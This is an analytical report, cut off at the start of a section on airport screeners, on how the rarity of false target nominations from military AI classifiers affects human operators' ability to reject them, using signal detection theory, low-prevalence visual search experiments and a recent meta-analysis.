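# How the rarity of false machine target nominations affects operators' ability to catch them

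## The confirming operator's task and how errors in it are counted

Target confirmation is the step in a military strike, before anyone uses force, at which a person called the *confirming operator* accepts or rejects an object that software has identified as a target. The software is a classifier, which sorts objects in sensor data into kinds such as tanks, radars and civilian lorries. Each object it presents as a target is a *nomination*. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, note that governments respond to public worry about autonomous weapons by assuring people that a human will stay in the loop. That assurance means little if the operator accepts false nominations along with correct ones.

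When a classifier is seldom wrong, the operator seldom sees a mistake. Rarity causes problems in similar jobs, such as airport screening and radiology, where people look for things that are usually absent. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes experiments in which people missed a larger share of the items they were searching for when those items became rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Whether it applies to the confirming operator depends on what the operator is looking for and what counts as a miss.

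### From nomination to decision

*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018), a paper on target recognition, divides the work of identifying and destroying a target into four steps: obtaining sensor readings, classifying the object, determining whether the reading is reliable, and deciding whether to fire. The classifier performs the second step. It marks an object on a screen and displays a label, perhaps with a confidence figure. The confirming operator then inspects the imagery and any other available information about the place and time, and judges whether the label is right. The nomination moves on towards a strike if the operator accepts it and goes no further if the operator rejects it.

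The US military's Maven Smart System is one example of this in practice. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects an AI-detected target, compares the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects through surveillance feeds. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a version from the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in which computer vision helps soldiers identify and choose targets, and the software sends the resulting request up the chain of command for approval. More than one person may therefore approve the same nomination. This report is concerned with errors by the person who checks the label against the imagery, because a commander further up may see only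 a request that a soldier has already endorsed.

The operator could also be in an infantry squad rather than a headquarters. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes work on small drones that would automatically detect threats and report them to a squad.

Douer and Meyer distinguish two arrangements that public debate often conflates. With a human *in* the loop, the engagement goes ahead only if the operator authorises it; with a human *on* the loop, it goes ahead unless the operator aborts it. A confirming operator is in the loop, so strikes stop if the operator falls asleep. This doesn't protect against an operator who is awake but has fallen into the habit of pressing "accept". GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays the reporter Katrina Manson's account of a similar case, in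 which an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first came to click "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each object. The account is second-hand and includes no count of errors. It also leaves open whether the man was doing his job badly, because with a good enough classifier almost every one of those clicks would have been correct.

If the classifier works, most of the objects it nominates really are targets, and the confirming operator has to find the exceptions. In a search experiment or at an airport checkpoint, by contrast, most cases contain nothing of interest, and the searcher looks for the few that do. A nomination is *false* when the object is not a lawful target of the kind the label names. A school bus labelled as a missile launcher is a false nomination. So is an army lorry with the same label, because the decision to strike would rest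 on a wrong description. The "rare target" of the psychological experiments therefore corresponds to a false nomination, and its prevalence is the *false-nomination rate*, the share of nominations that are false.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A nomination is true or false, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
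| **True nomination** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful rejection |
| **False nomination** | Miss | Catch |

The same error can have different names in different literatures. Douer and Meyer model almost exactly this situation, but they call the military target the "signal", so a strike on something that is not a target is a false positive. In the table above, the same strike is a miss, because the operator failed to find the machine's error. Wolfe points out a similar problem with the word "sensitivity", which in medicine means the share of diseased patients whom a test finds and in psychology means something else, as explained below.

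Three rates summarise the table, and each has its own denominator. The *catch rate* is the share of false nominations that the operator rejects. The *wrongful-rejection rate* is the share of true nominations that the operator rejects. The *residual misidentification rate* is the share of all nominations that are both false and accepted:

residual misidentification rate = false-nomination rate × (1 − catch rate)

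Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 nominations, of which 20 are false, and rejects 15 of the false ones and 30 of the 980 true ones. The catch rate is 75%, the wrongful-rejection rate is about 3%, and the residual misidentification rate is 0.5% (five false nominations accepted out of 1,000). Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 96.5%, but it is a poor guide because an operator who accepted all 1,000 without looking would score 98%.

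The residual rate matters most to the people on the ground, and it can fall even as the catch rate gets worse. If an improved classifier cuts false nominations from 10% to 1%, and an operator's catch rate drops from 80% to 40% because errors have become so rare, the residual rate still falls from 2% to 0.6%. But a forecast based on the 80% catch rate measured with the old classifier would be 0.2%, a third of the true figure. This is why it matters how often false nominations appear in a test.

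The rates exclude targets that the classifier fails to nominate, since the operator never sees them. Calculating any of the rates also requires knowing which nominations were false. Wolfe notes that in radiology, a patient whose cancer was missed may leave the clinic and never return, so the error is never recorded. An accepted false nomination may also go unrecognised, particularly if the strike destroys the evidence. Operational logs can show how often operators press "reject", but to measure the catch rate someone must independently establish which nominations were false, and in practice that mostly means running a trial.

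### How the scene sets the false-nomination rate

It is tempting to treat the false-nomination rate as a property of the classifier, something the manufacturer could print on a data sheet. A test of the classifier alone yields two other numbers: the share of targets that it nominates, and the share of non-targets that it nominates by mistake. Turning these into a false-nomination rate takes a third, the share of objects in the scene that are targets. Douer and Meyer use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a nomination is true, and the false-nomination rate is what remains:

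false-nomination rate = (1 − t)·b / [t·a + (1 − t)·b]

where t is the share of objects that are targets, a the share of targets nominated and b the share of non-targets nominated.

A classifier that nominates 95% of targets and 0.1% of non-targets is accurate by most standards. In a scene with 10,000 objects, 100 of them targets, it nominates 95 targets and about 10 non-targets, so 9.4% of its nominations are false. If 5,000 of the objects are targets, it nominates 4,750 targets and only 5 non-targets, so about 0.1% of its nominations are false.

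| Targets among 10,000 objects | True nominations | False nominations | False-nomination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 9.9 | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9.0 | 0.9% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 5.0 | 0.1% |

The proportion of nominations that are false varies mainly because the number of true nominations changes, while the number of false ones stays nearly constant. How rare false nominations are therefore depends on how plentiful targets are as well as on the classifier's accuracy. For only 0.1% of nominations to be false in the scene with 100 targets, the classifier would have to nominate only about one non-target in 100,000, a hundredfold improvement.

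So the same operator with the same software could face very different rates in the course of one campaign. Against massed armour in open country, false nominations would be scarce. Weeks later, with most of the armour gone and the remaining vehicles hidden in civilian traffic, they might make up a tenth of the queue or more. (The table holds the classifier's own two rates fixed. Unfamiliar vehicles, decoys or bad weather would probably shift those too.)

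*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* applies the same logic to a single decision. A sensor reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York City. A sensible operator would adjust both figures for the setting, in the paper's illustration to 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York. Taking both readings at face value would ignore the setting, and discarding the unlikely one on principle would defeat the purpose of having a sensor. Such background knowledge is part of what a human adds to the machine, but it also leads an operator who expects nominations to be true to accept one, reasonably, on less convincing imagery.

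### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, quantifies that last point. Its main use is to separate how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from how inclined the observer is toward one answer.

Each time the operator inspects a nomination, they get some evidence that it is false, such as a turret that looks wrong or a vehicle parked outside a market. The amount of evidence varies between inspections, even for nominations of the same kind, because images are blurred and attention wanders. Over many inspections, the evidence from true nominations forms a bell curve centred on a low value, and the evidence from false nominations forms one centred on a higher value. The two curves overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between their centres,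 measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the operator cannot tell true nominations from false ones. The *criterion*, written c, is the amount of evidence at which the operator switches from accepting to rejecting, measured from zero at the midpoint between the two centres. An operator with a high criterion needs strong evidence of an error before rejecting a nomination.

An experimenter can recover both quantities from a trial. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the usual formulas, which for the confirming operator become

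d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful-rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful-rejection rate)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The operator who caught 75% of false nominations and wrongly rejected 3% of true ones has a d′ of about 2.5 and a criterion of about 0.6, a little on the accepting side of neutral.

Separating sensitivity (d′) from criterion matters because low sensitivity and a high criterion call for different remedies. Sharper imagery or a second sensor could raise d′, but an operator with a high d′ and a high criterion already has the information and still rejects nominations too rarely. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled visual search experiments and found that target rarity shifted the criterion, with no reliable change in sensitivity.

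Douer and Meyer assume that the operator and the classifier observe unrelated properties of an object, such as its optical and electromagnetic signatures. This assumption fails if both work from the same picture. A false nomination is then an object that looked enough like a target for the classifier to nominate it, and it may well look like a target to a person too. The operator's d′ for false nominations would therefore be lower than a test on randomly chosen vehicles would suggest. This complication does not arise in the search literature.

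### The criterion that makes the fewest errors

Where should the operator set the criterion? Suppose for the moment that a miss and a wrongful rejection are equally bad, so that the aim is simply to make as few errors as possible. Let p be the false-nomination rate. Before looking, the odds that a nomination is false are p to (1 − p). Looking yields some amount of evidence x. With the two bell curves centred at −d′/2 and +d′/2 and equally wide, evidence x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a false nomination as from a true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two figures, and the operator should reject when the resulting odds exceed one:

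[p / (1 − p)] · e^(d′x) > 1

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the point at which to switch:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

For an operator with d′ = 2, when half of the nominations are false, (1 − p)/p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best criterion is the neutral one. The curve for false nominations is centred at 1, one standard deviation above the criterion, and the 16% of it below the criterion are misses. When only 2% of nominations are false, (1 − p)/p is 49, its logarithm is 3.89, and the best criterion moves up to 1.95. This is almost one standard deviation above the centre of the curve for false nominations, so the operator misses about 83% of them. That share is about five times as large as before, although d′ has not changed.

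This looks like a mistake until one counts the errors over 10,000 nominations, of which 200 are false.

| Operator's policy (d′ = 2) | False nominations caught | Misses | Wrongful rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion, c = 0 | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 1,587 |
| Fewest errors, c = 1.95 | 34 | 166 | 16 | 182 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

An operator who keeps the neutral criterion catches 134 more false nominations but wrongly rejects 1,539 more correct ones. That is much worse if all errors weigh the same. But as the bottom two rows show, an operator who does the best possible job by this standard makes only 18 fewer errors in 10,000 than one who accepts everything.

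The benchmark depends heavily on the scene. In the sparse scene worked out earlier, where 9.4% of nominations are false, the same operator would make the fewest errors by missing 55% of the false ones. In the dense scene, where 0.1% are false, that figure rises to 99%. At rates between these, being better at telling false nominations from true ones helps considerably. When 2% of nominations are false, an operator with d′ = 3 would make the fewest errors by missing 42% of them.

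Douer and Meyer reach a related conclusion by measuring the human's share in the outcome as the uncertainty about the decision to engage that remains once the classifier's output is known. In their worked example, one object in five is a target, and the operator is fully rational and knows how good the classifier is. Once the classifier's d′ exceeds twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20%. The operator mostly repeats the classifier's answer because that is the best policy, not out of laziness or awe of the machine.

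### What a miss costs

The weak point in this argument is the assumption of equal costs. Wolfe remarks that in cancer screening and at airports misses and false alarms do not have the same importance, and the same surely goes for a strike on a school bus and a tank that gets away. Let k be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrongful rejection. (Strictly, k compares how much better a catch is than a miss with how much better a correct acceptance is than a wrongful rejection.) The formula becomes

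c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k] / d′

The criterion rises as false nominations become rarer and falls the more serious a miss is considered relative to a wrongful rejection. These effects cancel when k equals the ratio of true to false nominations. At a false-nomination rate of 2%, that ratio is 49, so an operator who regards one miss as being as bad as 49 wrongful rejections should keep the neutral criterion and will miss 16% of false nominations, the same share as if half of all nominations were false. The ratio is about 10 in the sparse scene and 950 in the dense one.

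Choosing k is a legal, moral and military judgement that signal detection theory cannot settle, and Douer and Meyer allow that a system's designers and its operators may judge differently. An operator using the neutral criterion rejects 16% of true nominations, which a commander may not tolerate when those are missile launchers about to fire. Still, anyone who thinks that an operator should catch most false nominations when only one in fifty is false is implicitly committed to a large k, or must find a way to raise d′.

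### Where people actually set it

People usually shift their criterion less than the formula prescribes for an ideal decision-maker. Locke and Robinson call this *conservatism* and describe it as common in healthy observers. Writers on the low-prevalence effect use the word differently. They call an observer conservative who demands a lot of evidence before reporting a target, which can mean having shifted a great deal. When 2% of nominations are false, an operator with d′ = 2 who moved only halfway to the best criterion would miss 49% of the false ones, compared with 83% at the best criterion.

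Why people stop short is not settled. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* cites a model in which they misjudge how common targets are, how serious errors are, or how closely targets resemble other items. An operator could easily misjudge all of these, especially how common targets are, because that varies so much with the scene. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* reports that people often underuse information about frequencies, though they do not ignore it. Several studies it cites found that people responded to frequencies they had experienced rather than only read in a summary.

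Recent measurements suggest that frequency shifts people's decision criterion more than reward does. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, had 319 people judge which of two squares contained more dots. In some conditions, a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be right. In others, it told them that a correct answer on one side would earn three times as many points. The two cues should shift the criterion equally. With frequency cues favouring the left, the median criterion was 0.58 against an optimum of 0.76 when the cue came before the dots, and 0.75 against 0.95 when it came after. With reward cues favouring the left, it was 0.19 against 0.69 when the cue came before, and 0.30 against 0.73 when it came after.

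The shortfall for frequency should be treated with some caution. Participants shifted too little for the odds the experimenters had given them, but the cues were right on only 66% of trials, about two to one, and for those odds the participants shifted slightly too far. The shortfall for rewards does not have this problem, and it agrees with the results of a tone-discrimination task, re-analysed by Locke and Robinson, in which one answer paid four times as much as the other. The best criterion in that task was 0.4 from neutral, but volunteers without mood or anxiety symptoms averaged 0.13.

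This weakens the hope that high stakes will keep operators alert to rare errors. Suppose a confirming operator made three-quarters of the shift warranted by rarity but only a third of the opposite shift warranted by the harm of a miss, roughly as the dot-counters did. Then k = 49 would no longer cancel the effect of a 2% rate, and with d′ = 2 the operator would miss more than 40% of false nominations instead of 16%. This figure is only an illustration, because the online experiment put points at stake rather than lives, and used a ratio of three to one rather than 49 to one.

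## Laboratory experiments on searching for rare targets

The criterion formula gives the best policy for an ideal observer when targets become rare. To find out what people do, psychologists mostly use *visual search*, a task in which an observer looks for a given kind of object in a display of many objects and reports whether it is there. In the usual laboratory version, half of the displays contain a target. Wolfe contrasts this with breast screening in North America, where three or four of every thousand women screened are likely to have cancer.

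In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs on a noisy background, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. If a confirming operator's catch rate behaved the same way, it would fall from 93% to 70% as false nominations became rarer, even if they were no harder to recognise. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later experiments that found the effect with simple lines and letters, driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

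Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after repeatedly and correctly answering that no target is present, people start to end their searches sooner, and so give up on some displays before finding the target.

### Did observers see the targets they missed?

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected a simpler cause, that observers who had pressed "absent" many times in a row might press it again out of habit and notice the target too late. They had 20 young adults each search 1,400 displays of 3 to 18 photographs for a tool. A tool appeared in 50% of the displays in one block, 10% in another and 2% in the longest. Half of the observers could press an extra key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

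| Displays containing a tool | Misses, no extra key | Misses, extra key, first answers | Misses, extra key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Without the key, the miss rate tripled as tools became rare. With it, observers took back well over half of their misses in the rarest block. Observers without the key also responded 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before it appeared, although nobody had told them they had made a mistake, which suggests they had noticed the target. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were errors of action by people who had noticed the target, and that researchers might therefore safely put more targets into their experiments than occur in practice. If this inference holds, it would also justify testing confirming operators with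 plenty of false nominations.

This finding rests on little data. Each group had ten people, and each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest block. Misses after correction still rose from 4% to 10%, a rise that was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily fail to detect a real one. The displays were also easy. The photographs did not overlap, and observers reported a tool on fewer than 1% of the displays without one. With so few doubtful objects, a stricter criterion for reporting a tool could change few responses.

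Michael Van Wert and colleagues repeated the test in 2009 with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Across three experiments, the chance to correct an answer did not eliminate the effect. Slips seem to explain much of the effect when a target is obvious once seen, but much less when recognising it takes judgement. An "undo" button would probably help an operator who accepts a school bus labelled as a missile launcher and realises the mistake a second later, but not one who really took a lorry under camouflage netting for a launcher.

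Making people slow down has not worked well either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the remedies that Wolfe and other colleagues tried in 2007, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped observers find more of the rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff object that people penalized for fast answers may delay starting the search, so slower answers may not mean longer searches. A compulsory delay before the "accept" button becomes active could fail for the same reason.

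### Judging an object and deciding to stop

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that the rarity of targets changes two separate decisions. Observers decide whether there is enough evidence to call each object a target. If they haven't found one, they also decide when to stop looking and answer "absent", a point called the *quitting threshold*. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence about each object and stop sooner.

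A target can therefore escape because the observer never reached it, or because the observer looked at it and dismissed it. Put simply,

miss rate = 1 − r(1 − m)

where r is the chance of reaching the target before quitting and m is the chance of dismissing it once reached. Suppose that with common targets r is 95% and m is 5%. The observer misses about 10%. If rarity lowers r to 80% and raises m to 20%, the miss rate climbs to 36%. These values are invented, but they show how two fairly modest changes can combine into a large one.

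The first of the paper's two experiments tested a rival idea, that people become quick and careless with whichever answer they give most often. Targets appeared in 98% of simulated bags, so "present" became the habitual answer. According to a summary reprinted in the Schneier on Security blog post *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, observers made more false alarms, as a shifted criterion would predict, but their "present" answers got no faster, and their rare "absent" answers became much slower. In the second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 displays. Wolfe and Van Wert found that the criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" tracked prevalence, while sensitivity and the time taken to answer "present" did not. A single overall criterion cannot easily explain that pattern, because it does not account for how long people keep searching.

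Eye-tracking studies support the idea that observers stop searching early. Many misses at low prevalence involve targets that the observer never looked at, according to the research reviewed in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments that manipulated the stopping point directly. The experimenters controlled how long a successful search took by adding a target to the display while the observer was already searching. When targets appeared after two seconds rather than four, people inspected fewer objects before deciding that other displays had no target. In one experiment they gave up more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people who saw unaltered displays. Observers apparently learn how long to keep searching from how long it usually takes to find a target.

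Observers can also rely on expectation when looking doesn't settle whether a target is present. In *Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* (2013), observers doing a hard search reported targets faster when targets were common, and they responded in a similar pattern even in an experiment that contained no targets, so some of their answers must have been guesses about what was likely. An operator with a blurred image and a classifier that is nearly always right has good reason to guess that a nomination is true.

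### Rare hazards on the road

In most search experiments, it is hard to tell how many misses come from stopping the search early and how many from demanding more evidence. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, largely ruled out early stopping. They recruited drivers aged 20 to 35 online and showed them clips from real dashboard cameras. The drivers reported whether each clip showed a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Every clip lasted a third of a second whatever the driver did, so drivers could not save time by ending their search early.

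The researchers varied how often hazards appeared and what participants learned about their answers.

| Conditions | Frequent hazards: share missed | Rare hazards: share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip, 50% or 4% hazards | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| The same, with a chance to change each answer | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Feedback after missed hazards only, 50% or 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| No feedback after clips, 50% or 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
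| Feedback after every clip, 10% or 1% hazards | 36.6% | 56.9% |

In the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% as misses rose. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and sensitivity did not change reliably. The effect persisted when participants could change their answers, as it had in Van Wert's luggage experiment. The second row differs from the first by only a few percentage points, and the two rows come from different participants, so slips could have contributed only a little to the effect.

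With hazards in 4% of clips and a d′ of about 2.5, the formula gives 1.26 as the criterion that produces the fewest errors. An observer using it would miss half of the hazards. The participants missed fewer, so by this standard they reported hazards slightly too readily. Their misses count as a failure only if a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm, as it is on a road.

In the last experiment, half of the participants read a warning that people often miss rare events and an instruction to look out for them, but this made no reliable difference. With 16 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the result gives little reason to expect a brief warning in operator training to solve the problem. The 1% figure is also rough, because each participant saw only five hazards in that session, so a single miss changed their miss rate by 20 percentage points.

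### Items rarer than one in a hundred

The difficulty with five hazards gets worse at lower rates. At 0.1%, the false-nomination rate in the earlier dense-scene example, each observer would be shown one target or none in an ordinary laboratory session.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search images of luggage for illegal items. Players searched for 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them on only 27% of their appearances, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). On a logarithmic curve, a fall in frequency from 1% to 0.1%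 lowers detection by as many percentage points as a fall from 10% to 1%.

That would be alarming for anyone who runs a very accurate classifier. Some caution is needed, though, because the two bands contain different items. A player may miss an object they have hardly ever seen because it is unfamiliar or hard to see, as well as because it is unexpected. Missing a knife in a game also has little consequence for the player.

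However, the frequencies in the game are for each kind of item, and a bag may contain an illegal item of another kind. Mitroff compares this with mammography, where perhaps one scan in a hundred shows cancer but a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found something similar in a continuous task with no separate displays. Observers missed more of the targets that differed from their surroundings in orientation during sessions where most targets differed in colour.

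There are also different kinds of false nomination. Suppose that 2% of nominations are false, that half of these are buses labelled as launchers, and that ten other confusions make up the rest in equal numbers. Each of those ten then occurs in only 0.1% of nominations. An operator might get good at catching buses and still accept nearly all the other false nominations. A trial would not show this if it reported a single catch rate, or if it used buses for all its false nominations because images of buses were easy to get.

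### Sixty-two comparisons pooled

Caruso and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis of the search experiments in July 2026. They looked for experiments that compared a target prevalence between 1% and 30% with one between 40% and 60%, and obtained usable data for 62 comparisons from 29 publications. These do not include the founding 2005 experiment or the road experiments, so the road results count as separate support.

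Caruso and colleagues combined results from different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread among observers. They subtracted the value for rare targets from the value for common ones, so a negative g for the criterion means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare. The average g for the criterion was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). If criteria follow a bell curve, the typical observer of rare targets was stricter than about 96% of observers of common ones. The average g for sensitivity was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), which is compatible with no change.

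The figure of −1.80 is in units of how much observers differ from one another, so a small movement in the criterion c can yield a large g if everybody makes it. It does not mean that c moved by 1.8. Forecasting an operator's catch rate requires the movement in c itself, such as the 0.75 that Kosovicheva and colleagues measured. The meta-analysis provides strong evidence that the criterion moves and in which direction, but weaker evidence of how many targets people miss as a result.

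If the absence of a reliable change in sensitivity extends to confirming machine nominations, a trial with many false nominations could measure an operator's d′ correctly and still give the wrong catch rate, because only the operator's criterion would differ in use. But the finding is an average over tasks, and Caruso and colleagues calculate that a new study could find a change in sensitivity anywhere between −0.66 and 0.92 in their units.

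The criterion shift also varies widely. In the same meta-analysis, the range expected for a new study runs from −3.50 to −0.10, or from nearly twice the average effect to almost no effect. About 64% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The type of image, the time limit and the observers' expertise did not reliably explain these differences, though an earlier meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz, with 37 effects from 13 publications, reported smaller shifts with simulated baggage and larger ones with simple shapes.

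The average may also be too high. Smaller, less precise studies reported more extreme shifts than larger ones (Egger's test, p = 0.013), as would be expected if small studies that found little shift often went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think genuine differences between experiments are the likelier explanation. Either could produce the pattern, and it is hard to tell which did because fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons came with enough data to use. Only a great many missing null results could erase a shift of this size, but a true average of, say, two-thirds of the published one would not be surprising.

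Shifts were larger by about 0.05 units of g for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. It would be a mistake to extend that linear trend to lower prevalence. It predicts practically no further change from 1% to 0.1%, because the difference is less than one percentage point. The logarithmic curve from Airport Scanner predicts a collapse in detection over that range, and the formula for the fewest errors also implies a large shift, from a criterion of 2.3 to 3.5 for an operator with d′ = 2. The pooled experiments cannot show which prediction is right, because most used a prevalence of 2% to 5% and the inclusion rules excluded anything below 1%. Airport Scanner, a phone game, is therefore the most relevant evidence for the best classifiers working among plentiful targets.

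### Observers who never learn whether they were right

Apart from the gap in prevalence, *trial-level feedback* best explained the differences between experiments. In experiments with this feedback, observers are told whether they were right after every trial, meaning each display and its answer. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was 0.97 larger with such feedback than with no feedback, a difference more than half the size of the average effect. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback summaries at the end of a block made no reliable difference, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication.

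The results with road clips were similar, on a smaller scale. Without feedback after each clip, participants missed 23.6% of common hazards and 26.6% of rare ones, a difference that chance could explain. They had, however, read at the start that hazards would be rare, and they saw their overall accuracy every 60 clips. Caruso and colleagues also describe a face-matching experiment and a blood-cell identification task in which the effect appeared only with feedback.

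Without feedback, rarity can push people the other way. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots one at a time and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots declined from 50% of the series to 6%, people became more likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. Their judgements shifted similarly when they decided whether faces were threatening or whether proposed experiments were unethical. As examples of a category became scarce, people widened the category to include cases they would previously have excluded, an effect Levari and colleagues named *prevalence-induced concept change*.

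Two research traditions had thus found opposite effects of rarity. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found both effects in one experiment, reported in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each series, half of the first 200 dots were blue. After that, only a tenth were, and the change was not announced. After the change, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they did not. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results.

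The proposed explanation is that observers know roughly how often they have given each answer and adjust accordingly. Someone who has said "not blue" thirty times in a row may wonder whether they are being too strict, and say "blue" a little more often. Feedback also shows observers their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are purple dots that the observer called blue, and someone who sees those mistakes pile up will say "blue" less often.

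For a confirming operator, the rare answer is "reject". Without feedback, an operator who has accepted hundreds of nominations in a row might start to doubt some that they would have accepted a week earlier, such as a launcher with an odd outline. The catch rate would hold or improve, but wrongful rejections would increase. With full feedback, the operator would learn that most of their rejections were mistakes and become more reluctant to reject. The laboratory evidence therefore does not support a single prediction for all operators, even about whether the catch rate would rise or fall.

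In more realistic tasks, withholding feedback has mostly cancelled the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Caruso and colleagues mention a weak reversal in judgements of skin lesions, but no reliable reversal with road hazards or blood cells. The effect can also occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their observers' first answers still showed the effect clearly, although the researchers told them before every 200 displays whether targets would be common or rare. Van Wert's luggage experiments also gave no feedback after individual images, and they showed a smaller effect than a similar 2007 study that did. People evidently have other ways of learning that targets are rare, which for an operator would include a briefing on the classifier's accuracy and the system's reputation among colleagues.

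Operators in the field are likely to receive incomplete, and perhaps one-sided, feedback. If they reject a nomination and the vehicle then fires a missile, they will hear about it. If they accept a false one, they may hear nothing. Kosovicheva and colleagues tested the opposite imbalance by telling participants only about the hazards they had missed, and the prevalence effect shrank. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues falsely told observers that they were missing more cancers than they really were, and the observers became too willing to report cancer. By the same reasoning, an operator who hears only about wrongful rejections should drift towards accepting everything. None of these experiments tested that kind of feedback, although it may be the most realistic for target confirmation.

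Feedback can also affect people's judgments after it stops. When people in the shape experiment of Lyu and colleagues completed the series with feedback first, they kept their strict criterion through the next series, and the category did not widen. Operators who train on a simulator that gives feedback on every answer might likewise carry the criterion they adopted there into the field.

### From a search display to a nominated object

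None of the observers in the original or follow-up experiments had to contradict a machine. An operator who rejects a nomination overrules a system that has usually been right. The label on the screen could make rejection, the rare answer, harder to give than in an ordinary search task, but it could also help by showing the operator exactly what to check for.

The classifier also shows the operator where to look. In the two-threshold account, this puts r close to one, because an operator will almost always reach an object with a box drawn round it. This should remove the misses in which the searcher's eyes never landed on the target, which the eye-tracking experiments suggest are common. That alone makes the jump in misses from 7% to 30% a poor forecast for target confirmation. The road-clip experiments are a closer match because they measured judgement with the viewing time fixed, and Levari's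 dot experiments are closer still in that people judged one object at a time.

Operators could still stop early, though, by skipping checks on a nomination. An operator can glance at the box and accept the label, or can zoom in, compare a second sensor and look at what surrounds the vehicle. These extra checks take time and nearly always confirm the label. Operators who learn this may stop making them and then judge on poorer evidence. In the laboratory, d′ stays steady as targets become rare partly because the experimenter decides what observers can see. Where operators decide how much evidence to collect, rarity could lower their effective d′ as well as raise their criterion, and search experiments with fixed images would not reveal the drop in d′.

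The experiments were also shorter than an operator's work, and less depended on the results. Fleck and Mitroff tested their observers for about 80 minutes. Kosovicheva and colleagues paid theirs £4.50 for each of two half-hour sessions, plus a bonus for finishing both. An operator may use one system for months, long enough to learn its typical mistakes and also to stop expecting any. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far rarity shifted the criterion, but they compared studies that used different images and procedures, and the professionals were radiologists and airport security officers.

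## Airport screeners and mammogram readers

Many of the observers in the search experiments were volunteers with little practice, and nothing bad happened when they missed a target. US airport screeners, by contrast, must complete 40 hours of classroom teaching, 60 hours of training on the job and a set of certification tests before they screen anyone, according to a 2016 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Radiologists train for years. A miss in either job could lead to deaths. If training and real stakes removed the effect of rarity, it would pose little problem for a trained confirming operator.

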